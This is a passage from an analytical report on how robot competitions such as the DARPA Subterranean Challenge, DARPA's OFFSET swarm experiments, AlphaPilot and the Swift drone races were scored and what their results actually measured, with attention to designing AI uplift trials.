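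Under the rules, the team that scored its last point earlier won a tie. CERBERUS scored its last point with more than a minute left and CSIRO Data61 with less than 30 seconds left, so CERBERUS received $2 million and CSIRO Data61 $1 million.

This is a sensible way to award a prize, since rescuers would want the same information sooner, but it is weak evidence that one team was better. Kottege and colleagues, citing the organisers' analysis, write that CSIRO Data61 was one minute, one centimetre or one extra report away from winning. The centimetre presumably refers to a report that fell just outside the 5-metre radius. CSIRO Data61 had also won the preliminary round, in which CERBERUS came third, so it would probably have won the prize if DARPA had added up all three runs.

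Larger gaps could also be due to chance. If two teams are equally good and each has an even chance of finding any one of the 40 artifacts, their scores will differ by five points or more almost one time in three. Real scores probably vary more, because a robot that gets stuck early misses every artifact further along its route. The five-point gap between the winners and MARBLE is therefore not strong evidence of a difference in ability, but the gap between 23 points and 2 clearly is.

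The score also leaves out much of what the robots did. Two CERBERUS robots found eight artifacts each, although one had walked 687 metres and the other only 240. Explorer, a team from Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State universities, came fourth on points but apparently covered the most area, judging by the title of its own account, *Exploring the Most Sectors at the DARPA Subterranean Challenge Finals* (Cao, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023). The organisers later compared the teams on other measures, including the accuracy and coverage of their maps and the time of their first successful report. They also calculated how the scores would have changed with a radius other than 5 metres.

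### Real robots and simulated ones

In the Virtual competition, a team chose its robots from an online catalogue, within a budget of 1,000 credits and with no more than five of any one model. It then uploaded the software for each robot and had no further part in the search. The software ran in worlds that the team had never seen, and no person could intervene. DARPA's rules defined the score as an average of averages:

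score = (1/m) × Σ (average points over n runs in one world), summed over m worlds

Running the software in several simulated worlds tested whether it could cope with different places, and repeating the runs in each world reduced the effect of luck. *DARPA SubT Final Competition*, an account by Open Robotics, which built the simulator, lists nine teams and eight worlds in the final. Each world had 20 artifacts, so a single run in each could have earned at most 160 points. The winning team, Dynamo, scored 223, so the published scores are evidently totals over several runs per world rather than averages. Open Robotics used 1,824 cloud computers for 58 robots, which is exactly the number needed for three runs per world if each team's run took one computer per robot plus two more. In that case, the Virtual ranking was based on 24 runs per team and the Systems ranking on one, and Dynamo found 223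 of 480 artifacts, or 46 percent.

More worlds would have been better still. If scores vary between worlds with a variance of B, and between repeated runs in the same world with a variance of W, the variance of the average is

B/m + W/(mn)

With 24 runs in total, the second term is W/24 however the organisers divide the runs among worlds. The first term is B/8 with eight worlds and B/24 with 24, so one run in each of 24 worlds gives a more reliable average than three runs in each of eight, though 24 worlds take more work to build.

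The physical Circuits of 2019 and 2020 had used another rule. According to *CERBERUS* (2022), an earlier paper about the winning team, a team's total was the sum of its best run on each course. This rewards inconsistency. Suppose one team always finds 8 artifacts, and another is equally likely to find 4 or 12. Both average 8. But if only the better of two runs counts, the first team still gets 8 while the second averages 10. In an uplift trial, such a rule could make AI appear to help when it had only made people's results more erratic.

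The two competitions ran in parallel, which raises the question of whether success in simulation predicted success with real robots. The table combines the Department of War's list of the three best teams in each Circuit with the three best teams in the Final Event.

| Event | Systems competition | Virtual competition |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel Circuit, 2019 | Explorer 25, CoSTAR 11, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB 10 | Coordinated Robotics 50, BARCS 21, Sodium-24 Robotics 14 |
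| Urban Circuit, 2020 | CoSTAR 16, Explorer 11, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB 10 | BARCS 150, Coordinated Robotics 115, Robotika 21 |
| Cave Circuit, 2020 | No event | Coordinated Robotics 169, BARCS 166, Dynamo 158 |
| Final Event, 2021 | CERBERUS 23, CSIRO Data61 23, MARBLE 18 | Dynamo 223, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB 215, Coordinated Robotics 212 |

No team appears on both sides of any row, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because only four teams in the whole challenge entered both competitions. Two teams can be compared directly in the final. CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, a team from the Czech Technical University and Laval University, came second in simulation and sixth with real robots. Coordinated Robotics finished within 5 percent of the winner in simulation, but its real robots found 2 of 40 artifacts and tied for last place. Two teams are too few to calculate a useful correlation, but they show that a team can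 do very well in simulation and still do poorly with real robots.

The earlier physical events did not predict the final results well either. Neither CERBERUS nor CSIRO Data61 had been among the top three in the Tunnel or Urban Circuit, and the winners of those events came fourth and fifth in the final. But the teams had changed their robots and software between events, and each result rested on only a few runs.

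The simulation-to-reality gap is only one possible reason the two rankings differed. Open Robotics used laser scans and photographs to copy the real courses and robots, and simulated weak radio signals and falling rocks. But the simulator gave each virtual robot its exact starting position and direction, which real robots had to work out from the markers at the gate. The Virtual competition also had a fixed budget and no supervisors or hardware to repair, whereas the Systems competition did not limit the cost or number of robots. To isolate the effect of simulation, the organisers would have had to run the same software on the same kinds of robot in both settings, with a supervisor in both or neither.

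The Virtual competition is nevertheless attractive for an uplift assessment because one person can compete alone. Dynamo, a privately funded team of one, beat eight other teams. A trial could therefore enrol many individuals and count each as a separate case. Because everyone submits finished software, the score reflects only what each person built.

### What the score says about drones

A team received the same point whichever robot found the artifact, so the official results do not show how well any team's drones flew. Six of the eight finalists in the Systems competition had drones. MARBLE did not, and still came third. Biggie and colleagues note that drones are very hard to use in tight underground spaces, where they encounter turbulence from their own propellers.

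Tranzatto and colleagues report how many points each robot earned for CERBERUS, the winning team. The four walking robots earned all 23. With 18 minutes left, CERBERUS launched its only drone of the run to explore the upper part of a large cavern. The drone instead began exploring the space above the staging area where it had taken off. The team had no way to mark that space as out of bounds, and had left out an older function that would have sent the drone through the starting gate first. A safety pilot landed it. The drone scored no points, but the fault lay in the instructions about where to search, so its score is not evidence about its state estimation or control.

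Much of the course was also unsuitable for drones. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (Petrlík, Petráček and colleagues, 2022) reports that DARPA announced the approximate size of the passages before the final. About 65 percent of the course would have a cross-section of less than 5 square metres, and only 15 percent would have more than 100. Some areas lay behind openings about a metre high or a metre wide. The large chambers, where a drone has the greatest advantage over a walking robot, could therefore be deep inside the course.

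A drone that flies from the entrance deep into the course uses up much of its battery on the way. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), which covers CSIRO Data61's earlier work, mentions an unbranched entrance tunnel about 250 metres long. In the Urban Circuit, a drone from the Czech Technical University covered 100 metres in 200 seconds. At that speed it would have needed more than eight minutes to reach the end of such a tunnel, before it could choose where to search. CSIRO Data61 therefore had large ground robots carry its drones into the course. CERBERUS planned to do the same with its walking robots, but finished the work only after the contest. Tranzatto and colleagues regretted this, because the final course contained a huge cave-like chamber where a drone would have been useful.

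Weight and airflow caused further problems. The CERBERUS drones were too small to carry the radios that linked the ground robots into a network, so they connected to the nearest ground robot by ordinary Wi-Fi. Petrlík and colleagues add that propellers disturb the air around a gas sensor and drown out sounds, so drones are poor at detecting some artifacts. National Chiao Tung University, in Taiwan, tried blimps, which could bump into walls without harm and stay in the air longer. But the blimps had trouble fitting through narrow passages and were susceptible to air currents in the tunnels. The team also failed to train reliable software to steer them, because its simulator could not reproduce how a blimp moves.

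Drones had some successes in the earlier Circuits. The Czech Technical University's drones flew into the mine of the Tunnel Circuit, located artifacts and returned to the entrance by themselves. *The MRS UAV System* (2020) reports that, as far as its developers knew, the drones explored further into the tunnels than any other team. In the Urban Circuit, the same team's drones explored 2,867 cubic metres of one floor of an unfinished nuclear power plant. Drones from CERBERUS flew up and down staircases. These flights earned points only if the drone also found an artifact, recognised it and got the report back to the supervisor.

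Teams chose different robots in simulation than in the physical competition, even though the scoring rule was the same. Drones made up 37 of the 58 robots in the Virtual final, while all six of the best teams in the Systems final used walking robots. One likely reason is that a crash in the simulator ends a robot's run but destroys nothing. Catalogue prices may also have made drones attractive.

To measure flight with this score, organisers could allow only drones, or they could credit each point to the robot that earned it and put some artifacts where only a drone can see them. DARPA's rules mentioned artifacts on upper levels that a robot might detect only from a raised position, but each was worth one point, the same as a backpack on the tunnel floor.

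## What did DARPA's drone swarm experiments measure?

DARPA's OFFSET program (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) did not score its teams, unlike the Subterranean Challenge. From 2017 to 2021, it ran field experiments with swarms, large groups of robots that one person commands together. DARPA wanted a small infantry unit in a city to be able to use 250 or more air and ground robots. In mock towns, mostly on military training grounds, the robots surveyed buildings and searched for objects, while simulated defences could disable them. Printed patterns represented everything the robots had to find, so the experiments did not test whether robots could recognise real objects.

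DARPA hired Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN as integrators. Each built a complete system, with a fleet of small commercial robots, a simulator and an interface for the person in command. Other teams ran short projects, called sprints, that each added one component to an integrator's system. *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)* (Chung, 2021), a briefing by the program's manager, reports 35 sprints in five rounds. In one project, SoarTech wrote software for ground robots to search a building together. In another, Sentien Robotics supplied a trailer that launched, recovered and recharged drones.

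DARPA held six experiments and cancelled a seventh because of the pandemic. Under Chung's schedule, the missions were to grow from 50 vehicles for at most half an hour to 250 vehicles for four to six hours.

### From 250 vehicles to a completed task

The final experiment took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. By then, the target number of vehicles was less clear. Roque reported in *DARPA hosting final drone swarm demo in November* that DARPA wanted one person to control more than 200 vehicles, twice as many as in 2020. The Northrop Grumman team's own account, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023), describes the question as whether one operator could control more than 150.

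The table combines their figures with those from two papers about the Raytheon BBN swarm, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) and *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023). It leaves out simulated vehicles.

| | Raytheon BBN | Northrop Grumman |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the fleet | 183 | 274 |
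| Vehicles set out on 18 November | 140 | 181 |
| Vehicles in use | 74 different ones on 16 November | 174 at the same time |
| Vehicles that completed their task | No published figure | No published figure |

On 18 November both swarms operated together. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) mentions more than 300 platforms in combined operations. This probably refers to the 321 vehicles the two teams had set out, including any that didn't move. Raytheon BBN's commanders deployed 110 different vehicles that afternoon, though some of these may have been simulated.

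Raytheon BBN had intended to bring at least 250 vehicles. Before the experiment, Brown and Adams calculated that the planned launch area had room for only 206 at the team's own safety distances. The drones needed space between them because they relied on GPS outdoors, and their positions could be off by 5 metres.

Both teams could add simulated vehicles to a mission, and the Raytheon BBN commander gave them orders in the same way as real ones. Simulated vehicles are useful for rehearsal, but they inflate the number deployed. On 16 November the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, nearly 30 of them simulated. Some real drones failed to take off, while the simulated ones always carried out their orders and never got in a real drone's way.

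Some drones that took off also didn't finish their tasks. The mock defences disabled large numbers of Raytheon BBN's drones soon after the launch on 16 November. Drones flew back to the launch area by themselves if they were disabled, had finished their task or were low on battery. Brown and Adams report that most of the drones were back within 15 minutes, but they don't say how many returned for each reason. The commander spent some of the mission's busiest minutes trying to work out which of the returning drones had succeeded.

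Northrop Grumman's account has a similar gap. The team mostly attempted only the first of the mission's four phases, surveying the town, because its ground robots could not navigate precisely enough to enter buildings. In one run with 100 vehicles, the swarm detected about 600 printed patterns in 20 minutes. That may be nearly a third of the 1,901 the organisers had put up, but Taranta and colleagues do not say how many the vehicles could have seen from outdoors.

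The accounts of vehicle losses have no totals either. On 17 November, in gusts of 45 kilometres per hour, some of Raytheon BBN's older drones began to fall almost as soon as the mission started. Adams and colleagues think the wind probably tilted them past a limit at which they stopped correcting, but don't report how many fell. Taranta and colleagues mention occasional collisions and repairs. They attribute most failed tasks to vehicles that could not locate themselves or navigate accurately, but don't give a count.

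### How hard the commander worked

In the most detailed published measurement from OFFSET, Adams and colleagues studied the two people who took turns commanding the Raytheon BBN swarm at Fort Campbell. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and did not steer individual vehicles. The team had prepared a plan made up of tactics, such as sending four drones to look at a building's walls and one to look at its roof. The commander started each part of the plan, software chose the nearest suitable drones, and each drone planned its own route. In a statement from Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

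During 12 shifts, a chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking load every five seconds. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so the researchers used a constant for visual load. It came from a model of an earlier laboratory task in which one person supervised a single simulated aircraft. They calculated the overall score as

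workload = 100 × (measured load + average load for the missing parts) ÷ 70.4

where 70.4 is the highest total in the laboratory model. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

The average score was 46.6. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent, or about half an hour in total) were in the overload range, and none showed underload. The commanders' own ratings were lower, averaging 33 on a scale that ended at 100. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots.

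This result is weaker than the number of estimates suggests, because they come from only two people, both of whom had helped develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours a week. Four of the 12 shifts used only simulated vehicles, commanded from a hotel conference room because it was raining. In another shift, which had the largest swarm, the two people shared command, and the researchers have data for only one of them.

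The noise meter also kept failing. On the five shifts when it worked part of the time, only 22 percent of its readings were usable, and the researchers filled in the rest with random values around the average. Visual load was scored as a constant, so it couldn't rise when the commander had the most to look at. If that constant made every score five points too low, the true share of overload would be more than a tenth, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Stress caused an error in the other direction by raising the commanders' heart rates, which made them appear to be doing more physical work than they were.

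The changes during a shift are more informative than the average. On 16 November, 16 percent of the workload estimates were in the overload range while official visitors were watching, compared with 5 percent after they left. The longest unbroken overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the mobile network was failing and the commander was trying to command 30 simulated vehicles. Only one self-rating was due at a moment of high estimated workload that day, and nobody recorded it because of a distraction. A commander later recalled sending out vehicles when the position data was at least 30 seconds old: "We were flying blind." So equipment failures seem to have strained the commanders at least as much as the number of robots did.

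A low score is also ambiguous. On 18 November one commander scored about 35 while waiting for a colleague to start the mission plan. A commander can have little to do because the swarm is running smoothly or because it isn't running at all. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed to measure what the swarm achieved as well as the commander's effort. To find out how workload depends on swarm size, they would also have needed to give the same commander the same mission with, say, 25, 50 and 100 vehicles.

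### Robots per operator

The ratio of robots to operators, OFFSET's most prominent number, has the same weakness. Taranta and colleagues describe a more careful version called fan-out, which estimates how many similar robots one person can handle:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below a set minimum, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to instruct it. If a robot needs one minute of instruction and then works alone for nine, one person can run ten of them, a fan-out of ten. If one person instructed 174 robots separately, at five seconds each, every robot would have to work alone for more than 14 minutes, about as long as a small drone's battery lasts.

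The operators avoided this limit by giving one order to many vehicles at once. This is a real advantage, but the ratio can then rise just because the groups get bigger. The formula guards against this by requiring a minimum level of performance, but the figure of 174 comes with no such minimum.

The ratio also depends on who counts as an operator. Northrop Grumman had one person at the controls, plus a commander who decided what to do, an engineer who monitored the vehicles, a field operations officer, a network engineer and eight or nine support staff. Counting all 13 or 14 people lowers the ratio from 174 vehicles per person to 12 or 13. A trial of AI help would also need a rule about who counts, because a participant with an AI model and an experienced colleague may achieve more than a participant with the model alone.

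### Demonstration and measurement

One success is enough to demonstrate that something is possible, but a measurement shows how often it happens and under what conditions. Northrop Grumman demonstrated that one person could have 174 real vehicles in use at the same time, a considerable achievement. Without completion rates, though, nobody outside the program can work out how many vehicles a user would have to send to get a task done, or whether more reliable software would help more than a bigger fleet.

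The published results don't show which integrator had the better system either. The two used different vehicles, radio networks and interfaces, and when they operated together, DARPA gave each its own half of the town. Progress is also hard to measure, because each experiment moved to a new site and the missions became more difficult as the swarms grew. Raytheon BBN's swarm grew from at most 85 real vehicles in December 2019 to 183 two years later, but this shows only that the team could field more robots.

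Brown and Adams published counts of blocks, which they recorded whenever a drone could find no clear route. In simulated launches at Fort Campbell, total time blocked was a better measure than the number of blocks. Drones parked 2 metres apart had the fewest blocks but spent more time blocked in total than drones parked 4 or 5 metres apart, because many got stuck near the launch area and never flew far enough to meet another obstacle.

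Brown and Adams also compared the first hour of the real mission on 16 November with 20 simulated runs of its opening plan. The number of new blocks rose and fell at similar times in both, with a correlation of 0.82. But at one heavily defended building, the simulated drones blocked one another many times, while the real ones never did because the defences had already disabled them. The simulator had no defences, so it could predict congestion fairly well and still be wrong about how many drones would complete the mission.

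There is good evidence that OFFSET was meant to develop swarms and combine new components quickly, not to rank two contractors. *DARPA Autonomous Drone Swarm Program Completes Urban Field Experiments* (Ball, 2019) quotes Chung as saying that the pace of the experiments required teams to take risks, and a public ranking might have made them more cautious. Microwave Journal reports that DARPA's staff gave the integrators data and analysis after each run, which they used to improve the next one. At Fort Campbell, the organisers installed 136 small computers and more than 8 kilometres of cable, partly to record what happened.

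This explains why DARPA published no ranking, but not why it published no completion rates, which it could probably have calculated from those records. Fast Lightweight Autonomy was also a development program, and its pooled completion rates appeared seven years after its last flights.

The program's purpose also suggests measuring its success by how much easier it became to build something new. Taranta and colleagues report that a new programming tool cut the time needed to develop a tactic from weeks to hours. This is closer to a measure of uplift than any count of robots, but it compares development times before and after the tool was introduced, with no control group. The developers had also gained experience by the time they had the tool, and the later tactics may have been simpler, so the tool's share of the time saved is unknown.

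## How did AlphaPilot select and rank autonomous racing teams?

Unlike OFFSET, drone races rank their entrants publicly. The first races for self-flying drones took place from 2016 to 2019 at IROS, an annual robotics conference, and they were slow. Hanover and colleagues report that the 2016 winner, a team from the South Korean university KAIST, passed 10 of 26 gates in 86 seconds. *Autonomous drone race* (2018) puts the distance at about 50 metres, so the drone averaged about 0.6 metres per second. The 2017 winner averaged half that speed, and the 2018 winner reached only 2.5 metres per second, according to *The Artificial Intelligence behind the winning entry* (De Wagter, Sheth and colleagues, 2021).

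Drones could already fly much faster on their builders' own courses than in competition. A year after the first IROS race, one research drone lost to an expert pilot by only a few seconds on its team's own track. De Wagter and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to unfamiliar venues, where teams had little time to adapt, gates were not quite where the map showed them, and the lighting suited spectators rather than the drones' cameras.

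AlphaPilot drew 424 teams from 81 countries. Its organisers were Lockheed Martin, a US defence company, and the Drone Racing League, which runs races for human pilots. They offered $1 million to the best team of 2019 and another $250,000 to the first team to beat a human. They chose nine teams by their combined score in three tests, but appear not to have published how many teams completed each test. In May, Lockheed Martin (2019) announced the nine teams, with 69 members in total, that would compete in a series of four races. The best six went on to the final.

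### Three tests before any real flight

The first test assessed only the people on each team, who answered five written questions and sent a video of up to three minutes. Under the rules in Lockheed Martin's *2019 Virtual Qualifier Tests*, judges scored the videos for experience, knowledge, cohesion, resources and enthusiasm, because they wanted teams that would last a year.

A questionnaire can't show whether a team's software works, but experience may have predicted how well teams raced. The three best teams of the season had all competed before. KAIST had won the first IROS race and the University of Zurich the 2018 one, while MAVLab, a drone laboratory at Delft University of Technology, had been racing since 2016. Without the test scores of all nine teams, this is only suggestive. An uplift trial could use a similar questionnaire to check that the groups with and without AI start out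 equally experienced.

In the second test, teams wrote software to find a gate in a photograph and outline the opening. They had about 9,300 labelled photographs for training, and the organisers scored the software on others that they kept secret. Lockheed Martin's *Alpha Pilot Challenge Webinar Q & A Log* (2019) gives the formula:

algorithm score = 35 × (2 × MAP − average time per image in seconds)

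Mean average precision (MAP) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliably the software's outlines overlap the true ones. A perfect, instant detector would have earned 70 points, and judges could add up to 30 for a two-page report.

The formula gave little weight to the detector's speed. The real drone's cameras took 60 images a second, so a detector had to process each image in about 0.017 seconds or less to keep up. A detector that took 0.1 seconds would score only 2.9 points lower than one that just kept up, the same loss as from a drop of 0.04 in MAP. But a drone flying at 8 metres per second travels 80 centimetres in 0.1 seconds. The organisers also timed the software on a cloud server rather than on the drone's computer.

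The photographs were easier to interpret than the images a drone captures in a race. They were taken with an ordinary Canon camera and left out gates with a corner outside the picture, and no scored photograph showed more than one gate. On the real courses, gates often stood in front of one another, and motion blurred the images. De Wagter and colleagues later tested the four versions of MAVLab's detector, one from each race, on 165 images from the team's winning flight. The average overlap between the detected and true gate outlines rose from 70 percent with the first version to 74, 76 and then 87 percent with the later ones. They attribute most of the last increase to new training images from the race venue and to artificial blur.

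A drone with an excellent detector can still fail to finish a lap. The Zurich team's detector reached an overlap of 96.4 percent on its own test images, but at racing speed the team's drone crashed in two runs out of five, mainly because another part of the autonomy stack failed.

The third test was a simulated race in FlightGoggles, a simulator from MIT, over a course of 11 gates and about 240 metres. *FlightGoggles* (2019) gives the score for one run as

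score = 10 × gates passed in order − time in seconds

with zero for a collision or for running out of time. Each team's software flew 25 versions of the course. Lockheed Martin told teams roughly where each gate would be, but shifted the gates by a small random amount in every version so that nobody could succeed by memorising a route.

A team's final score was the average of its best five runs out of 25, so it could crash in the other 20 without lowering its score. Suppose one team finishes all 25 runs in 30 seconds each, and another finishes five in 22 seconds each and crashes in the rest. The consistent team scores 110 − 30 = 80, and the team that crashes scores 110 − 22 = 88. The real results show the same risk-taking. The top 20 teams completed 43 percent of their runs. Only one team completed all 25, and the team in 14th place scored points in just four.

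The simulator also let teams avoid the hardest part of perception. It included a sensor, absent from the real drones, that reported where infrared beacons on the gates appeared in the drone's view. All of the top 20 teams used it, and 15 of them used no camera images. Because the photograph test involved no flying and the simulator mostly tested flying without vision, few teams had to show that they could combine the two before the first race.

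The published scores are anonymous, so nobody outside the contest can check how well the simulated race predicted the real ones. The rejected teams never flew the real drone, so the results can't show whether the tests picked the right nine teams.

### From Orlando to Austin

All nine teams used the same drone, the RacerAI, which the Drone Racing League built and maintained. It was 70 centimetres across, weighed about 3 kilograms and carried four cameras, motion sensors, a downward-facing laser and a computer. Its motors could lift 1.4 times its weight, which is very little for a racing drone.

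Each team flew alone and had three attempts per race, according to the Zurich team's paper, *AlphaPilot* (Foehn, Brescianini and colleagues, 2020). Teams knew the positions of the gates to within about 3 metres. The organisers had planned up to three laps of about 300 metres each, but cut the final to a single 74-metre run through five gates because of technical difficulties.

The first race, held in Orlando on 8 October 2019, had four gates in a roughly straight line. In 27 runs, only two drones got through the first gate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Spectacular Accidents in Drone Race in California* (the title gives the wrong state). KAIST won by passing two gates. MAVLab passed none because it had trained its detector in ordinary room light, and the show lighting over-exposed the gates.

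The tests therefore selected nine teams that were not ready to fly, but some improved quickly. In Washington on 2 November, MAVLab became the first team to complete a course, and it then won the two remaining races before the final.

MAVLab won the final and the $1 million prize in Austin on 6 December, finishing in 12 seconds. The Zurich team came second with an official time of 15 seconds. But Foehn and colleagues give their drone's time as 11.36 seconds, which would have beaten MAVLab, and they don't explain the difference.

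One possible reason is that the clocks started at different moments. In the races, each drone's software began to boot only when the race started, and the laser alone could take 1.5 seconds to become ready. A clock started at the signal includes this delay, but the simulated race was timed from the drone's first movement, which leaves it out. In a 12-second race, that difference can matter as much as a better planner. MAVLab avoided the wait for the laser by taking off at full power before it was ready.

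Accounts differ even on how many teams finished. Davide Scaramuzza, who leads the Zurich team, told the University of Zurich that only two did, but according to his team's paper, three did.

### Little practice and a choice of speed

MAVLab tuned its software on 60 remote test flights of 5 to 15 seconds each, at most 15 minutes of flight in total. Other people flew the drone and sent back the recordings. The test track was about 60 percent smaller than the race courses, so the drone could hardly reach full speed. The air density was also different. The day before each race, the team had one hour with a single drone, enough for two to seven short flights. It never tested the other four drones, any of which it might have to use in the race.

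De Wagter and colleagues ruled out reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, because they had too little flight time to find out how the simulator differed from the drone. The simulator for the races was also ready only a few weeks before Orlando, and its images could arrive half a second late, a longer delay than on the real drone. So the team trained a neural network to find gates, using 2,336 hand-labelled images, and relied mostly on conventional engineering for the rest. An AI model that wrote code quickly would have saved the team some time, but they would still have had to wait for test flights.

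The Zurich drone completed the course every time at 5 metres per second, but only 60 percent of the time at 8. It relied on visual-inertial odometry, which failed at higher speeds, and it could not correct its position when no gate was in view.

The race format still made the faster setting a sensible choice. If attempts are independent, a drone that finishes 60 percent of its runs will finish at least one of three with a probability of

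1 − 0.4³ = 0.94

At 5 metres per second, 74 metres takes at least 14.8 seconds, so the team could save more than 3 seconds by accepting a 6 percent risk of not finishing. Teams could also change their software between attempts, starting with a safe version and trying a faster one once they had recorded a time. Someone who had only one flight, or had to pay for the crashes, would choose a safer speed.

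MAVLab varied its drone's speed during the flight. The drone used one camera to find the gates and predicted its own motion between sightings, so blurred images affected it less. It flew at 7.5 metres per second when far from a gate, then slowed to 5.5 to line up. Once the software predicted that the drone would pass within 80 centimetres of the gate's centre, the drone accelerated as hard as it could. It slowed down if the gate was not where the map showed it.

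De Wagter and colleagues tested these ideas in simulation on the Austin course. Their original controller finished about half its runs at a competitive speed. Better handling of steep turns raised this to 8 out of 10, and the full-power take-off lowered it to 6. A straighter approach to the gates raised it to 9, and varying the speed with the risk raised it to 10, while the average speed rose from 4.7 to 5.4 metres per second. With ten runs per version, the difference between 8 and 6 could easily be chance, but the improvement from the first version to the last probably isn't. The team gained both speed and reliability, which the Zurich team could not do by raising its speed limit alone.

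### The race against Gabriel Kocher

After the final, MAVLab's software raced Gabriel Kocher, one of the league's professional pilots. Both flew the same model of drone, the RacerAI. MAVLab was not allowed to change any settings. On the first attempt, its drone hit the first gate because the organisers had moved the starting position by more than half the distance to that gate. It completed the other two attempts, which also began from unexpected positions.

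Pressman (2019), in *First Ever Pro Drone Race Gave an A.I.-Piloted Aircraft the $1 Million*, gives MAVLab's best time as 11 seconds and Kocher's as 6. Lockheed Martin's update gives 11.5 and 6.9 seconds, and De Wagter and colleagues put their drone's time at 12. Kocher was between 1.7 and 2 times as fast, depending on the account. This is a more useful human baseline than the one from Fast Lightweight Autonomy, whose results DARPA never published. But Lockheed Martin didn't report how many runs Kocher flew or crashed, so his completion rate is unknown.

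The reported speeds are even harder to rely on than the times. Lockheed Martin's update lists top speeds of 14.6 miles per hour (6.5 metres per second) for MAVLab and 24.7 miles per hour (11 metres per second) for Kocher. These are almost certainly averages, because multiplying them by the times in the same update gives 75 and 76 metres, about the length of the course. MAVLab's recordings show that its winning run peaked at 9.2 metres per second. Pressman's article mentions speeds of up to 90 miles per hour, more than four times that peak.

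A calculation by Foehn and colleagues suggests that the drone could have flown the final faster than their software flew it. Using a slow but thorough method, they computed that the fastest possible flight through the gates would take 6.5 seconds, close to Kocher's time. The computation took nearly eight minutes, too long to repeat in mid-air whenever a gate turned out to be in a different place. Their own planner took milliseconds and produced a path of about 9.3 seconds, which the drone flew in 11.4. More than half of the gap between 6.5 and 11.4 seconds therefore came from the planned path and the speed limit the team had set, and the rest came from the drone flying the path more slowly than planned.

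Lockheed Martin hoped to hold a rematch in 2020 but cancelled the season because of the pandemic. Human pilots were still ahead in 2019, but autonomous drones have since beaten them, first with Swift's wins in 2022 and then at the A2RL race in 2025.

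## What did Swift's wins over human champions show?

In June 2022, two and a half years after finishing second in AlphaPilot, the University of Zurich team raced its new system, Swift, against three champion pilots. Swift won 15 of 25 races using only the sensors and computer on the drone. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, believe Swift was the first autonomous mobile robot to reach world-champion level in a real-world sport. They published motion-capture recordings of the races and the results against each pilot, so their human baseline is much easier to check than those of AlphaPilot and Fast Lightweight Autonomy.

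### Practice in a simulator, corrections from real flights

Swift's state estimation starts with visual-inertial odometry from an Intel tracking camera, 100 times a second. These estimates drift at racing speed, so Swift, like other racing software, corrects them using a map of the gates. A neural network finds the gates' corners in the camera images, and the software works out the drone's position from where they appear. A Kalman filter then estimates the drift and subtracts it from later estimates. If the tracking camera puts the drone 6 metres from a gate and the corners put it 5.6 metres away, the filter treats part of the 40-centimetre difference as drift. The more reliable the gate measurement, the larger the correction.

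A second, much smaller neural network flies the drone without following a planned path. It takes 31 numbers that describe the drone's estimated motion, the position of the next gate's corners relative to the drone, and the previous command. It outputs a total thrust and three rates of rotation, the same commands that human pilots give with their remote controls.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained this second network by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that MAVLab had ruled out for AlphaPilot. At every step, the simulator calculated a reward:

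reward = progress towards the next gate + camera direction + smoothness of commands − crash penalty

Progress is how much closer the drone has come to the centre of the gate since the previous step. A simulated drone that moves from 8 metres away to 7.8 earns points for 0.2 metres, and one that flies away from the gate loses points. The camera term rewards keeping the next gate in view, which makes the position estimate more accurate. Training then makes the network more likely to repeat commands that led to higher total rewards. It ran 100 simulated drones at once, for 100 million steps in all. This took 50 minutes on one workstation and was equivalent to 23 days of flying, according to Michigan Public's *An AI quadcopter has beaten human champions at drone racing* (2023).

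A network trained only in this way flew poorly on a real drone because the simulation didn't match reality closely enough. The team had the network fly the real course for about 50 seconds in total, using motion capture to track the drone's position, while the drone recorded what its own sensors would have estimated. The difference between the two records was the estimation error at each point on the course. This error varied from flight to flight, so the team used a statistical model to generate many plausible versions of it. The errors in the simulated physics were mostly the same each time, so the team could estimate them from similar moments in the recordings. The team added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the network for another 20 million steps. A second round of corrections changed the simulated lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

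The team also tested how much the corrections contributed. In a simulator with ideal physics and perfect position data, three other methods could fly the course, and one that followed a precomputed fastest path had the best lap time. With realistic physics or sensor errors, none of the three completed a lap, while Swift still did. The test favoured Swift, because the team had trained it with the same statistical model that generated the sensor errors. When the team gave the other methods this model too, they completed more of the course, but only Swift finished it reliably. The real flight data therefore helped every method, but does not fully explain Swift's advantage.

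For an uplift assessment, the 50 seconds of real flight may be a bigger obstacle than the 50 minutes of training. An AI model could help a participant write the training code, but the participant would still need a hall with motion capture to copy Swift's method. Later racing teams have found ways to do without one.

### The races in the hangar

The course had seven square gates in a space 30 by 30 metres and 8 metres high, and each lap was 75 metres. A world-class pilot from outside the team designed it. The hardest part was a Split-S, in which the drone rolls upside down after one gate and dives in a half-loop back through another gate below.

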